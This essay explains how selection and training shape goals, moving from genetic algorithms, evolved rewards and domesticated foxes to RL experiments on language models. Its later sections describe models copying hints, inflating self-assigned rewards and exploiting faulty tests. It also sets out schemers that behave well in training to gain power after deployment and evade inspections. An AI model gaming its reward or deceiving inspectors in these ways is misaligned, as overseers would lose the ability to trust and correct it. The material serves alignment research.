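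This happens because selection is too weak. In the average string, at least about half the bits are 1s, so a string with 97.1 per cent 1s has at most about 1.94 times the average fitness and leaves at most about 1.94 offspring. When each bit mutates with probability 1/n, only about 37 per cent of offspring are exact copies. The string therefore leaves at most about 0.71 exact copies of itself, and most mutations make it worse. Good strings disappear faster than selection can replace them, even in a larger population.

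A rough calculation suggests that crossover would not solve the problem even in an infinite population. Suppose that crossover keeps the positions independent and that a share p of the bits at each position are 1s. Selection raises p by (1 − p)/n per generation, and mutation lowers it by about (2p − 1)/n. The two effects balance at p = 2/3, so the population stops improving when a third of its bits are still wrong, even though Holland's inequality is true in every generation.

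The proofs for the version with crossover are weaker. Pietro Oliveto and Carsten Witt showed in *On the Analysis of the Simple Genetic Algorithm* that this version needs exponential time on OneMax if the population is smaller than about n^(1/8), a limit they later raised to about n^(1/4). For strings of 10,000 bits, the later limit is a population of about ten. Doerr also objects to the word "exponential", because the proved bound has the form 2^(n^c) with c no greater than 1/80. At c = 1/80, the value of that expression is below 3.5 for every n up to 10²⁰.

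Upper bounds can be just as uninformative about actual runs. For Royal Road functions on n bits with blocks of r bits, *Level-Based Analysis of Genetic Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization* (2015) proves that a genetic algorithm needs at most on the order of n^(r+1) evaluations. For 64 bits in blocks of eight, this bound is about 10¹⁶, ignoring a constant factor. The genetic algorithm in the experiments on R1 took about 61,000 evaluations.

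Crossover provably makes the search much faster on some functions. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) describes the "real royal road" functions of Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener, on which a simple genetic algorithm with crossover takes polynomial time and a broad class of algorithms with only mutation almost certainly takes exponential time. In one of them, fitness increases with the number of 1s until they make up two thirds of the bits, and is also higher for strings with long unbroken blocks of 1s. Strings with more 1s than that have fitness 0, except for the string of all 1s, which is the best. Mutation would have to change all the remaining 0s at once, but crossover can join 111111000 and 000111111 at a cut near the middle to produce 111111111. The proof depends on a function whose fit strings contain complementary parts of the solution, and on a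 population that keeps both kinds long enough for crossover to combine them.

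## Goals that evolution produced in simulated agents, animals and humans

Animals learn much of their behavior during their lives, guided by signals such as pleasure and pain. Evolution shapes both the signals and the brain that learns from them. A simulation can copy this with an outer process that selects agents by their fitness and an inner process in which each agent learns from a reward. Researchers can then compare the reward with the fitness directly, which they cannot do with a real brain.

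### Evolved rewards in simulated agents

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early simulation of evolving agents in 1991. The agents lived among edible plants and predators, and each inherited two small neural networks. The action network chose the agent's moves, and the evaluation network converted what the agent sensed into a single number rating its situation. The genes fixed the evaluation network for life but set only the starting weights of the action network, which then learned to repeat moves that raised the evaluation.

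Agents in this world never received information about their fitness. If an agent's genes made it evaluate predators as good, it learned to approach them and usually left no offspring. Populations that combined evolution with learning survived longer than populations with only one. In one very long run, selection at first preserved the genes that made agents value food. Later, the inherited action networks led agents to food from birth, and the genes for valuing food began to drift. Selection acts on a value only through the behaviour that the value causes, so selection stops maintaining the value once the behaviour has another cause.

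Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, replaced evolution with an exhaustive search. Their agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each step it is not hungry, and a meal prevents hunger for only one step. Water gives no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The food and water are in different corners from one life to the next, so the agent has to learn where to go, and it has 75,000 steps to do so.

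The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning rewards to the four combinations and measured the average fitness that each produced. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward that copied fitness would have 0 in both cells of the top row and 1 in both cells of the bottom row. The best reward also penalizes thirst. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps, so a hungry agent that drinks avoids about 0.4 in penalties, almost as much as the 0.51 it gains from a meal. Every reward that beat the best one based on hunger alone included a penalty for thirst, but agents ate too seldom if the penalty was too large.

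The likely reason is that the agent's life is short. With unlimited experience, an agent rewarded only for eating would learn that it has to drink first. But water is useful in all of these worlds, and if the reward already includes this fact, the agent only has to learn where the water is.

In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes, and the agent had to eat it immediately after opening one. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of a life of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards made a hungry agent prefer opening a box to doing anything else. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they had already learned about the boxes when the food appeared. Agents with the best reward based on fitness began to learn about the boxes only after the food appeared. If it had never appeared, the agents with the first reward would have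 kept opening boxes for no benefit.

Some of the values in the table may also be nearly arbitrary. An agent was seldom thirsty without being hungry, so the value of 1.0 for that state can't have had much effect on fitness. In a world where thirsty agents could eat, it would have a large effect, because a thirsty agent would get twice as much reward from a meal as one that wasn't thirsty.

The search included rewards that copied fitness, but a different reward produced the highest fitness. Weak selection cannot explain this difference between reward and fitness, because the search was exhaustive.

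What an agent learns can even seem unrelated to its fitness. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes simulated agents that were selected for finding food, while learning adjusted their networks to predict what they would sense next. Learning to predict made them better at finding food. But agents whose ancestors had evolved without this learning became worse at finding food when they began to learn prediction. Selection had apparently favoured networks in which the two abilities improved together. An inner objective can therefore improve fitness in the population where it evolved without doing so in general.

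### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia that selected foxes only for tameness. Trut, who continued his work, reports in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that it started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm. To test each pup, experimenters offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. In later years, they let no more than about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females breed. They did not train the foxes, so that any increase in tameness would have to be inherited.

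By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, who had to add a new top grade to their scale. Pups in that grade made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation, and 70 to 80 per cent of the population by the late 1990s.

Other traits changed as well. After 12 generations, the foxes' blood levels of certain stress hormones were little more than half those of a control group, and after about 30 generations they had halved again. Pups began to fear unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later instead of at six. Litters grew by about one pup on average. Some foxes had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, although most of the new physical traits remained rare. Belyaev proposed that genes affecting behaviour also regulate early development, so selection for tameness changes both. The experiment became the main evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a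 set of traits that supposedly appears whenever people breed animals for tameness.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the foxes' ancestors to farms in eastern Canada. Breeders there had kept foxes since the 1880s and deliberately bred them for white markings. Some of these foxes were already friendly, and some had floppy ears. In the published data that Lord and colleagues collected, white patches occurred in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 and 1 per cent. Ears that stayed floppy for longer than usual were almost as common in the unselected foxes (0.17 per cent) as in the selected ones (0.23 per cent).

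Even the larger differences could be due to drift, because few foxes founded the population at each stage of its history. Evidence that selection for tameness spread the white patches would have to include data showing that tamer foxes were more likely to have them, and Lord and colleagues found no such data. The Price equation cannot replace this evidence, because its selection term is positive whenever the foxes chosen for breeding had more white patches than the others, even if the breeders picked them by chance and the patches had no link to tameness.

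Trut had also reported shorter and wider snouts. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (Kistner, Zink and colleagues, 2021) measured 73 skulls and found almost no difference between the selected and unselected foxes. Both groups differed from wild Canadian foxes two to three times as much as from each other, so most of the change in skull shape cannot have come from Belyaev's selection.

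*Defining the Domestication Syndrome* objects that the critics' criteria are so strict that they exclude traits most domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the evidence is weak even under a looser definition. For example, one comparison of brain size used as its wild type Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) accepts that domestic animals share a variable set of changes but attributes them mainly to altered breeding conditions, such as less competition between males.

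Experiments on other species provide some support for Belyaev. *The domestication of the larynx* cites an experiment in which selecting wild-caught rats for tameness also changed their physiology and brain chemistry, and *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* reports another behavioural side effect in the ancestors of chickens. The evidence that selection for tameness changes other behaviour and stress responses is therefore much better than the evidence that it changes ears and tails.

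The foxes' friendliness also extended beyond the test. Foxes that escaped from the farm came back within days, and those raised as pets formed close bonds with their owners. Here, selection for friendly behaviour does seem to have produced a friendly motive. But a fox cannot understand that it is taking a test, so the breeders did not have to worry about foxes that behaved well only to pass.

### What selection favoured in humans

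Biologists usually say that natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of a person's genes that reach later generations through their own children and through relatives they help to reproduce. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece carries a quarter of her aunt's, so helping a sister raise two children she would not otherwise have had counts as much as having one child.

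People who wanted above all else to maximize their genetic fitness would live very differently. They would not use contraception to have fewer children than they could raise, yet women in most rich countries now have fewer than two on average. Men would compete to donate sperm, which could give them dozens of children with almost no effort or expense. Nobody would choose a sweetener because it has no calories. The desires for sex and sweet food did serve fitness when sex usually led to children and sweetness was a sign of ripe fruit.

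Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" (2022) generalizes from this, arguing that even intense optimization for a simple and exact criterion does not make that criterion the goal of the resulting mind. Yudkowsky also emphasizes that humans acquired contraception in a burst of technological progress far too fast for natural selection to respond to. A rapid rise in an AI's abilities could similarly reveal a mismatch that did not appear in earlier tests.

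In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects an AI's abilities to extend to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour, and he calls the moment when this happens a "sharp left turn". His argument centres on human evolution. Abilities that evolved for hunting and making tools also worked for physics and spaceflight, but human motives did not come to track fitness any better. Soares's explanation is that false beliefs get corrected when they lead to failures, as when a bridge designed with bad physics falls down, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that differs from the one training selected for.

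Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that the result is hard to predict. Selection for survival gave humans a liking for sugar, which led them to invent sucralose, a sweetener with almost no nutritional value. Someone who had watched early humans and knew exactly what selection favoured would be unlikely to have guessed this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to please its users might similarly produce a system that prefers some strange substitute for pleased users once it can create one.

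In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues explain why such mismatches might arise. If a baby cared only about its genetic fitness, then when it stubbed its toe it would need to know about genes and work out how the injury affected its expected number of descendants. The goal of avoiding pain is easier for the genome to specify and quicker for the baby to act on. The results of Singh and colleagues fit this explanation, because their agents also gained more fitness from a goal that was easier to learn from.

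### The dispute over the comparison

Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes produce a brain that learns but do not specify its values. The brain forms a concept such as death through experience, and the genome cannot encode in advance which neurons will represent it. Genes can make sweet tastes rewarding, but a person's values develop as the brain learns from many such signals. In *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, Turner and Pope therefore recommend studying how people acquire values during their lives, since this has happened in billions of people and human evolution happened only once.

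This still leaves a mismatch, now between the reward and the values learned from it. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the outer search also chose only a reward, and the agent learned the rest. If the reward corresponds to pleasure and pain, developers still need to know which values it will produce, and Turner himself thinks those values usually differ from the reward. Turner is more hopeful than Yudkowsky because a person can come to care sincerely about a friend, even though no gene specifies that friend. This is evidence that learning from crude signals can produce good values, but it doesn't show which signals would do so in an AI.

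Byrnes makes a related objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of what human minds can do. Byrnes expects people to write AGI's learning algorithm themselves, so the code corresponds to the genome and one training run to one lifetime. Copying evolution would mean testing each small change to the code with a complete training run, which would be far too expensive.

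Byrnes still expects a brain-like system to develop dangerous motives by default if it learns from the kinds of reward that people currently know how to write. He relies on evidence from brains instead of evidence from evolution, but he keeps much of the conclusion.

Pope objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that selection was too slow to control what human brains learned. Selection changes the genome once per generation, while a brain that changed once a second would change almost a billion times in 30 years. For most of human history, nearly all of what a person learned was lost when they died. Once culture allowed people to pass on more of it, their abilities grew quickly without selection contributing. Pope expects no comparable jump in AI training, because gradient descent changes the network directly and the network keeps what it has learned.

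Evolution also receives very little information. Nolfi and Floreano point out that it gets a single number for a whole life, the number of offspring, while a learner gets feedback from its senses all the time. In the book *Out of Control*, Ackley describes looking for the least informative teacher possible and settling on death. The book also reports an experiment in which Ackley and Littman let simulated individuals pass on improvements acquired during their lives, which produced solutions almost twice as good as those from ordinary evolution.

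Pope's argument explains well why human abilities grew so suddenly, but goals can differ from the selection criterion without sudden growth. The outer search in Singh and colleagues' experiments tried every reward in the set, so it was not slow relative to anything. More frequent updates would not help in the maze with red doors either. In a 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes adds that a gap could open again if future systems keep learning on their own, faster than people can supervise them.

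In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope also denies that modern humans are a case of a trained system entering a new environment. People like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding. Their ancestors never had that experience, so ancestral and modern brains come from different training runs. The lesson for developers would then be to avoid rewarding behaviour they do not want.

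Defenders of the analogy can answer that natural selection trained the genome, which entered a new environment almost unchanged. Genes that produced a taste for fruit and honey now produce a taste for ice cream. Whether Pope is right depends on whether a trained network corresponds to a brain or to a genome, and it resembles both in some ways. The agent that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin is clearer evidence, because the same trained network played the new levels.

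In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Sotala questions whether selection had a target at all. He argues that selection favours particular traits in particular environments, and that fitness only measures how strongly it does so. In a cold climate, for example, selection may favour thick fur. On this account, selection gave early humans desires for food, sex, status and the company of children, and most people still have them.

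The description fits the Price equation, in which fitness is only a multiplier. Reward can be described the same way, as a measure of how strongly an update reinforces whatever produced an answer. But developers, unlike evolution, have an intention, and reward may reinforce traits they didn't intend. Sotala's point therefore weakens the claim that evolution failed at something, but developers still face this problem.

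Developers can also inspect and correct what they train, as Pope and Nora Belrose emphasize in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Unlike evolution, developers can read every parameter, choose the training data, test a system in thousands of invented situations and retrain it if they dislike the result. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has argued that breeding is a better comparison than evolution for this reason, and that humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least in the situations people face now.

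Yudkowsky replies that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that the detector misses. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate systems have a dangerous goal and that a test identifies nine of them. Rejecting those nine lowers the share of dangerous systems from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But running the same test again will not find the tenth, and if developers keep modifying systems until they pass, they may produce more systems with dangerous goals that the test misses. Inspection is still the best reason to expect AI training to turn out differently from evolution, though how much it helps depends on how good the tests are.

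### How much one case can show

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that selection always produces minds that want what it selects for, but they are much weaker evidence about how often such mismatches occur. Suppose a forecaster starts by treating every frequency of mismatch, from never to always, as equally likely. Observing one mismatch raises the expected frequency from 50 to 67 per cent, but the 95 per cent range still runs from about 16 to 99 per cent. Counting Belyaev's foxes as a case of agreement would bring the estimate back to 50 per cent. Both calculations assume that the observed cases are random draws from a group that includes AI training, which the critics dispute.

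Other animals add few useful cases because an animal such as a beetle cannot form the idea of genetic fitness, and so cannot want it. Humans could not have formed the idea until the nineteenth century, so selection could not have favoured people who wanted to spread their genes. A language model has usually been trained on text about rewards and graders before its RL begins, so this cause of the mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness may be absent. If it is, such models are more likely to seek reward than the human case suggests, but no more likely to adopt the intended goal.

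No selection theorem narrows the range of possible goals, since the Price equation would also hold if humans wanted only descendants. The explanation from Hubinger and colleagues is more useful for forecasting because it depends on a cause that may or may not be present. If a learner has little time and can't easily detect the criterion it is scored on, a simpler goal can score better. Developers can investigate whether their own training has these features.

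## Selection measured during the training of language models

Human evolution happened once, but researchers can train a language model many times from the same starting point and save a copy after every update. They can then measure which traits spread and whether the same ones spread when they repeat the run. Soubki and colleagues did this for traits that were not part of the reward. They use "hitchhiking" for both the spread and the decline of these traits.

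### A trait with no effect on the reward

Soubki and colleagues used a table instead of a neural network in their first experiment. The table had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and each of the 8,192 combinations had its own adjustable logit. They gave each combination a hidden quality, and higher-quality actions were more likely to earn a reward. They also marked some combinations as having a trait. The trait did not affect the reward, but they could make it more or less common among the high-quality actions.

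Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it correlated with high quality and declined when it correlated with low quality. The average reward followed the same curve in both cases, so it did not reveal whether the trait was spreading or declining. If no action had the trait at the start, nothing changed.

The correlation also limits how far such a trait can spread. Suppose half of the actions have the trait, and the score that determines which ones do has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If training put all the probability on the best of the 16 actions for every prompt, about 83 per cent of those best actions would have the trait, compared with about 17 per cent if the correlation were −0.5. Selection on the trait would then stop, because no other action would have any probability.

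### Copying the hint

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model with about half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt contained a hint, for example that another person had suggested option D. Only correct answers earned a reward, whether or not they agreed with the hint. Soubki and colleagues varied the share of correct hints from 10 to 90 per cent and trained the model three times at each level. Three further runs had no hints.

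The model answered 512 new questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint. The effect of the hints is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint was that option, minus how often it chose the same option when the hint was another. This difference is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

The middle columns of this table show what would happen at the start of training to a model that guesses at random. The last column shows how many runs ended with the model following almost every wrong hint.

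| Hints that are right | Guesses matching the hint that are right | Other guesses that are right | Runs that ended in copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a hint that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a guess, so copying it brings no advantage. If hints are right more often than that, a model that can't yet do the sums gets more answers right by copying them. Unlike the trait in the first experiment, copying can therefore affect the reward, even though the reward did not directly depend on whether the model used hints.

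When half of the hints are wrong, a model that copies all of them earns only about half of the available reward, while the model trained without hints learned to answer 99 per cent of the questions correctly when it saw them without a hint. GRPO does little to correct the copying, because a model that always copies gives eight identical answers to a question, which earn equal rewards and produce no update.

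Runs within a condition started from the same model and used the same reward rule, but only some ended in copying. The outcome probably depended on whether the model learned arithmetic before copying took over. Random sampling of answers may not be the only cause of the difference, because each run also had its own questions and hints. The covariance between copying and reward at the start of training would have given the same forecast for all three runs.

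Three runs are too few to estimate how often copying wins. One win in three runs is consistent with a true frequency of about 1 to 91 per cent, and two wins with about 9 to 99 per cent. The experiment therefore can't show whether copying is more likely when hints are right 90 per cent of the time than when they are right half the time. There is stronger evidence that copying wins only when hints are better than guessing, since it won in five of the nine runs with such hints and in none of the other nine.

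The result also depends on the model's size, because a larger model could solve these sums from the beginning and would gain no extra reward by copying. A larger model could still learn to use a shortcut on tasks that are hard for it, if one were available, but this experiment cannot show how often that would happen.

Soubki and colleagues suggest reducing an unwanted trait by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. That requires a good measure of the trait. For example, if 90 per cent of the hints are right, penalising every answer that matches its hint would mostly penalise correct answers.

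### What "prediction" means

Soubki and colleagues compare the measured change in each trait with a "prediction" from the Price equation. To calculate the prediction, they sample answers from the model before an update and compute the probability of each answer under the updated model. This gives the multiplier w for each answer, and the covariance of w with the trait is the predicted change. They then measure the trait directly in new answers from both models.

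In the hint experiment, the predictions summed over 100 updates came within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged over the three runs in each condition. But the calculation needs the updated model, so it accounts for a change that has already happened. The match confirms that 1,024 sampled answers for each version of the questions are enough to estimate the covariance. In the table experiment, the calculation included all 8,192 combinations, so the prediction had to match the measured change exactly, by algebra.

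The estimate tracks a run whether or not the run ends in copying, but it is not available before training.

A forecast has to use something known before the training update, such as the correlation between a trait and the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments about those pressures with numbers.

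### Internal features

The third experiment of Soubki and colleagues comes closer to a forecast. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on school-level word problems for 20 updates and followed features inside the network. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into many separate signals. Before training began, they chose 15 of the 32,768 features by their correlation with correctness in the model's first answers, which did not require knowing what the features meant. Five were the most strongly associated with correct answers (correlations of about 0.26), five were the most strongly associated with wrong answers (about −0.38), and five had almost no correlation with correctness and served as controls.

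Soubki and colleagues measured the features in a middle layer of the network and trained only the layers after it, to exclude a transmission term. For the ten non-control features, the predicted and observed changes then had a correlation of 0.98.

Unlike these predictions, the correlations with correctness were known in advance, and they did forecast the direction of change. Features associated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers became weaker. The features levelled off after three to five updates, so the covariance measured at the start was informative for only about a quarter of a short run. The model kept improving, from 16 per cent correct answers in the first few training batches to 63 per cent in the last few. The initial correlations did not determine how far each feature would move, and some of the controls also moved for a while.

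Ordinary training often updates every layer, so Soubki and colleagues repeated the experiment with all layers trainable. The transmission term was now large for some features. Among the five features associated with correct answers, its average size was 55 per cent of the average observed change, compared with 2 per cent among those associated with wrong answers.

Over the first three updates, selection raised the average of one feature by about 0.10 and transmission lowered it by about 0.15, for a net fall of about 0.05. All three runs showed this pattern, and a check with fresh answers confirmed it. A developer who watched only the average would have concluded that training was selecting against the feature. The same could happen with a goal, if researchers learned to measure one inside a network.

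The method also works less well when the saved copies are far apart. Across those first three updates, the multipliers were so uneven that 512 answers carried about as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. The estimate of the total change was still close. But a developer who wants to separate selection from transmission has to save and measure the model often.

### A model that grades itself

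In all of these experiments the grader stayed the same. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), the grader changed with the model. Qwen3.5-2B, this time the version trained for conversation, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer it chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria. In 30 runs, the request for a reward came with a statement that the model was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself. In another 30, the model was only asked what reward it would give its answer.

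All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models behaved very differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, some professed love for the universe, and one type of run produced a Party loyalist. Others wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense or said their own answers deserved full marks. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, the identities it claimed ranged from Llama-3, a rival company's model, to the Guardian Angel of China. Within a run, the answers to different questions were largely consistent.

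The claims about feelings are weak evidence of anything inside the models, because many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question. But the outcomes clearly varied, and all of them are consistent with what training selected for, which was answers that the model itself rated highly.

Chance must have started these differences, but drift alone is a poor explanation for their size. Drift has no preferred direction, whereas here an accidental change in the model could also change the rewards it gave afterwards. Suppose a model has two styles of answer, A and B, and gives each style a reward equal to its current share. Each step multiplies a style's share by 1 + r − R, where r is the style's reward and R is the average reward. If chance puts A at 52 per cent, its share rises to 53 per cent after one step and to over 99 per cent after ten. B takes over just as quickly if chance puts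 A at 48 per cent. If both styles received the same fixed reward, their shares would stay where chance had put them.

The softmax gradient favors outputs that are already common, which is a second amplifier that works even when the grader never changes. Runs scored by a frozen copy of the original model would help separate the two effects. Zhong calls the study mostly a toy project in which most design choices were not varied, so the size of each effect is still unknown.

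*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports experiments in which Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B graded their own work on three tasks. When the grades set the reward, the models learned to give themselves perfect scores and ignored the task. Zhong's training directly rewarded the model only for choosing a valid number, not a high one. Knowing that a model controls its own reward may therefore be enough to predict inflated grades, but it is almost no help in predicting the content of the answers.

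### Reinforcing beneficial traits

Unrewarded traits can also be good. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves it in others. They described 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious risks and openness to correction. A language model then turned these descriptions into realistic conversations in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering, with criteria for grading each answer. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier is real, and a good answer would be to withdraw the claim.

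These conversations replaced 5 per cent of an ordinary RL training mix. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training on the ordinary mix alone. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered subjects including deception, reward hacking, safety and health. Its average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

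A narrower version of the experiment gives better evidence that the traits spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model, adding only health conversations, and it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. One of these used coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating. Its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is best.

The improvement depended on rewarding beneficial traits. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with those rewards, but none did when Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations and rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions.

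The Price equation is compatible with this result and with its opposite. In the experiment with the policies "Alice" and "Bob", rewarding correct answers under one label made the model worse under the other. In OpenAI's experiment, rewarding honest answers about health made the model more honest about code. Both results depend on how the network connects its behaviour on different prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that a few broad traits control behaviour in many situations. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations tend to rise together, but only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.11. This correlation is also between models, whereas how far a trait spreads within one training run depends on how that one model's answers are related.

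The trained model might score higher because it refuses more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13 to 24 per cent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in ordinary conversations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. It might also behave better when it recognizes a test. It did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real users' data, though the average gain was 3.6 points instead of 9.1, so at least part of the improvement carries over to realistic prompts. Determining whether the model has the intended goals or has learned what graders like would require tests designed to detect reward-seeking.

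The good behaviour was also harder to undo. An instruction to give bad medical advice lowered the average score on five health evaluations by 0.25 for the ordinary model and by 0.12 for the model trained on beneficial traits. In another test, further training on bad medical advice lowered a general alignment score by 0.46 for a comparison model and by 0.07 for the model trained on beneficial traits. This comparison model had not gone through RL, so a long period of any kind of RL might have had the same effect.

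The error bars in the paper cover variation between test answers, not between training runs, so they give little indication of whether a second run would end in the same place. This is a serious gap, because runs in the hint experiment had different outcomes. Several versions of the training led to similar gains, which offers some reassurance. One of them included no conversations about health or science and still improved the model's health scores.

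An outside replication had mixed results. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own data because they did not have OpenAI's, and trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, for 100 updates. They reproduced the main findings, including the transfer to other fields and the greater resistance to harmful instructions, but the effects were much weaker on two other models. They suggest that their data were not good enough to improve those models, or that the newer ones had less room to improve. In either case, the effect of the same kind of reward would depend on the model being trained.

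### Instructions and earlier training

A model can learn different things from two training runs that reward the same outputs, because it also learns from the prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe inoculation prompting, a method that Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2025. During training, the prompt tells the model to misbehave. When the instruction is later removed, the model is less likely to misbehave than one that learned the same behaviour without the instruction.

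A model can pass a faulty test in a coding task by exploiting the fault. If the prompt asks for a program that passes the tests by any means, the model is following instructions when it does this. Without that request, the same program ignores what the user wanted. The grader gives both programs the same reward, but the update may strengthen obedience in the first case and disregard for the user in the second. In the Price equation, the covariance between reward and cheating could be the same in a training run with the instruction as in one without it. The difference between the resulting models would then appear only on prompts without the instruction.

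What a model has learned before RL may also matter. Geodesic's research focuses on the alignment-relevant properties a model has when heavy RL begins, and in its toy models the outcome depends strongly on them. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that such properties do not always last. Midtraining is additional training on documents, after a model's general training and before RL and similar methods. Midtraining on documents that portray misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations resembling those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of conversations and agents, it made little difference whether the documents had portrayed aligned or misaligned AI. A forecast based on a model's properties before RL therefore also needs evidence that those properties survive the training that follows.

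## Forecasts of AI goals that add assumptions to selection theory

The Price equation requires a new covariance at every update, so it cannot forecast a system's goals without further inputs. The forecaster must estimate how much reward each candidate goal would earn and how common it was before training, and then assume a rule for projecting these figures over later updates. Several recent models make such assumptions explicit, and researchers have begun to test their predictions.

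### Candidate motivations

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* builds its forecast from two parts. The first is that a cognitive pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets the pattern selected. The second is a set of other considerations, which Mallen calls implicit priors, that make some patterns more likely than others, regardless of the reward they earn. A pattern's influence is how much the system's actions depend on it, which researchers could estimate by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of the actions change.

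A motivation is a pattern that makes actions more likely when the system expects them to lead to some outcome X. To work out how fit a motivation is, Mallen draws a graph of causes and effects for a simple coding agent. The agent's actions determine how many tests its programs pass and how well a second network rates them. The two scores add up to the reward, which determines which patterns still have influence when the developers deploy the agent, and that influence has effects in the world. A motivation is fit if pursuing X also preserves the motivation's influence.

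Whether training strengthens a motivation can depend on the agent's abilities. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can raise the number only by passing tests, training strengthens this motivation. If it learns to edit the file without changing the reward that the training algorithm uses, the edits don't strengthen the motivation.

In this graph, no motivation is fitter than reward-seeking, because reward is the only cause of selection. But developers also inspect a system before they deploy it. They might run what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they credibly offer the system high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker takes the offer even if it knows the developers will respond by retraining it, while a system that wants to keep its influence refuses.

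A schemer wants something it can get only after deployment, so it behaves well in training to gain power later. It may earn slightly less than the maximum reward, for example because it mistakes a trap for a real opportunity to escape. But it has a reason to pass inspections, so inspections that remove reward-seekers could miss competent schemers. After deployment, a reward-seeker would probably keep responding to whatever incentives people gave it, while a schemer would try to gain lasting power.

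A mixture of narrower drives can also earn the maximum reward, for instance if it contains one drive for each kind of grader. Each drive only has to produce high reward in the situations where it is active. The mixture does worse in a new environment that none of its drives fits. If the system can work out what the grader rewards there, training strengthens whatever led it to work that out. Mallen therefore considers a mixture more plausible if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

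The implicit priors favour different motivations. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours scheming. But a schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the need for reward, and training may favour systems that skip this step. If a schemer never has a reason in training to do anything except seek reward, its long-term goal might even gradually disappear. Developers could also make the intended goal more likely by describing it clearly in the training data. Mallen doesn't assign numerical weights to these considerations.

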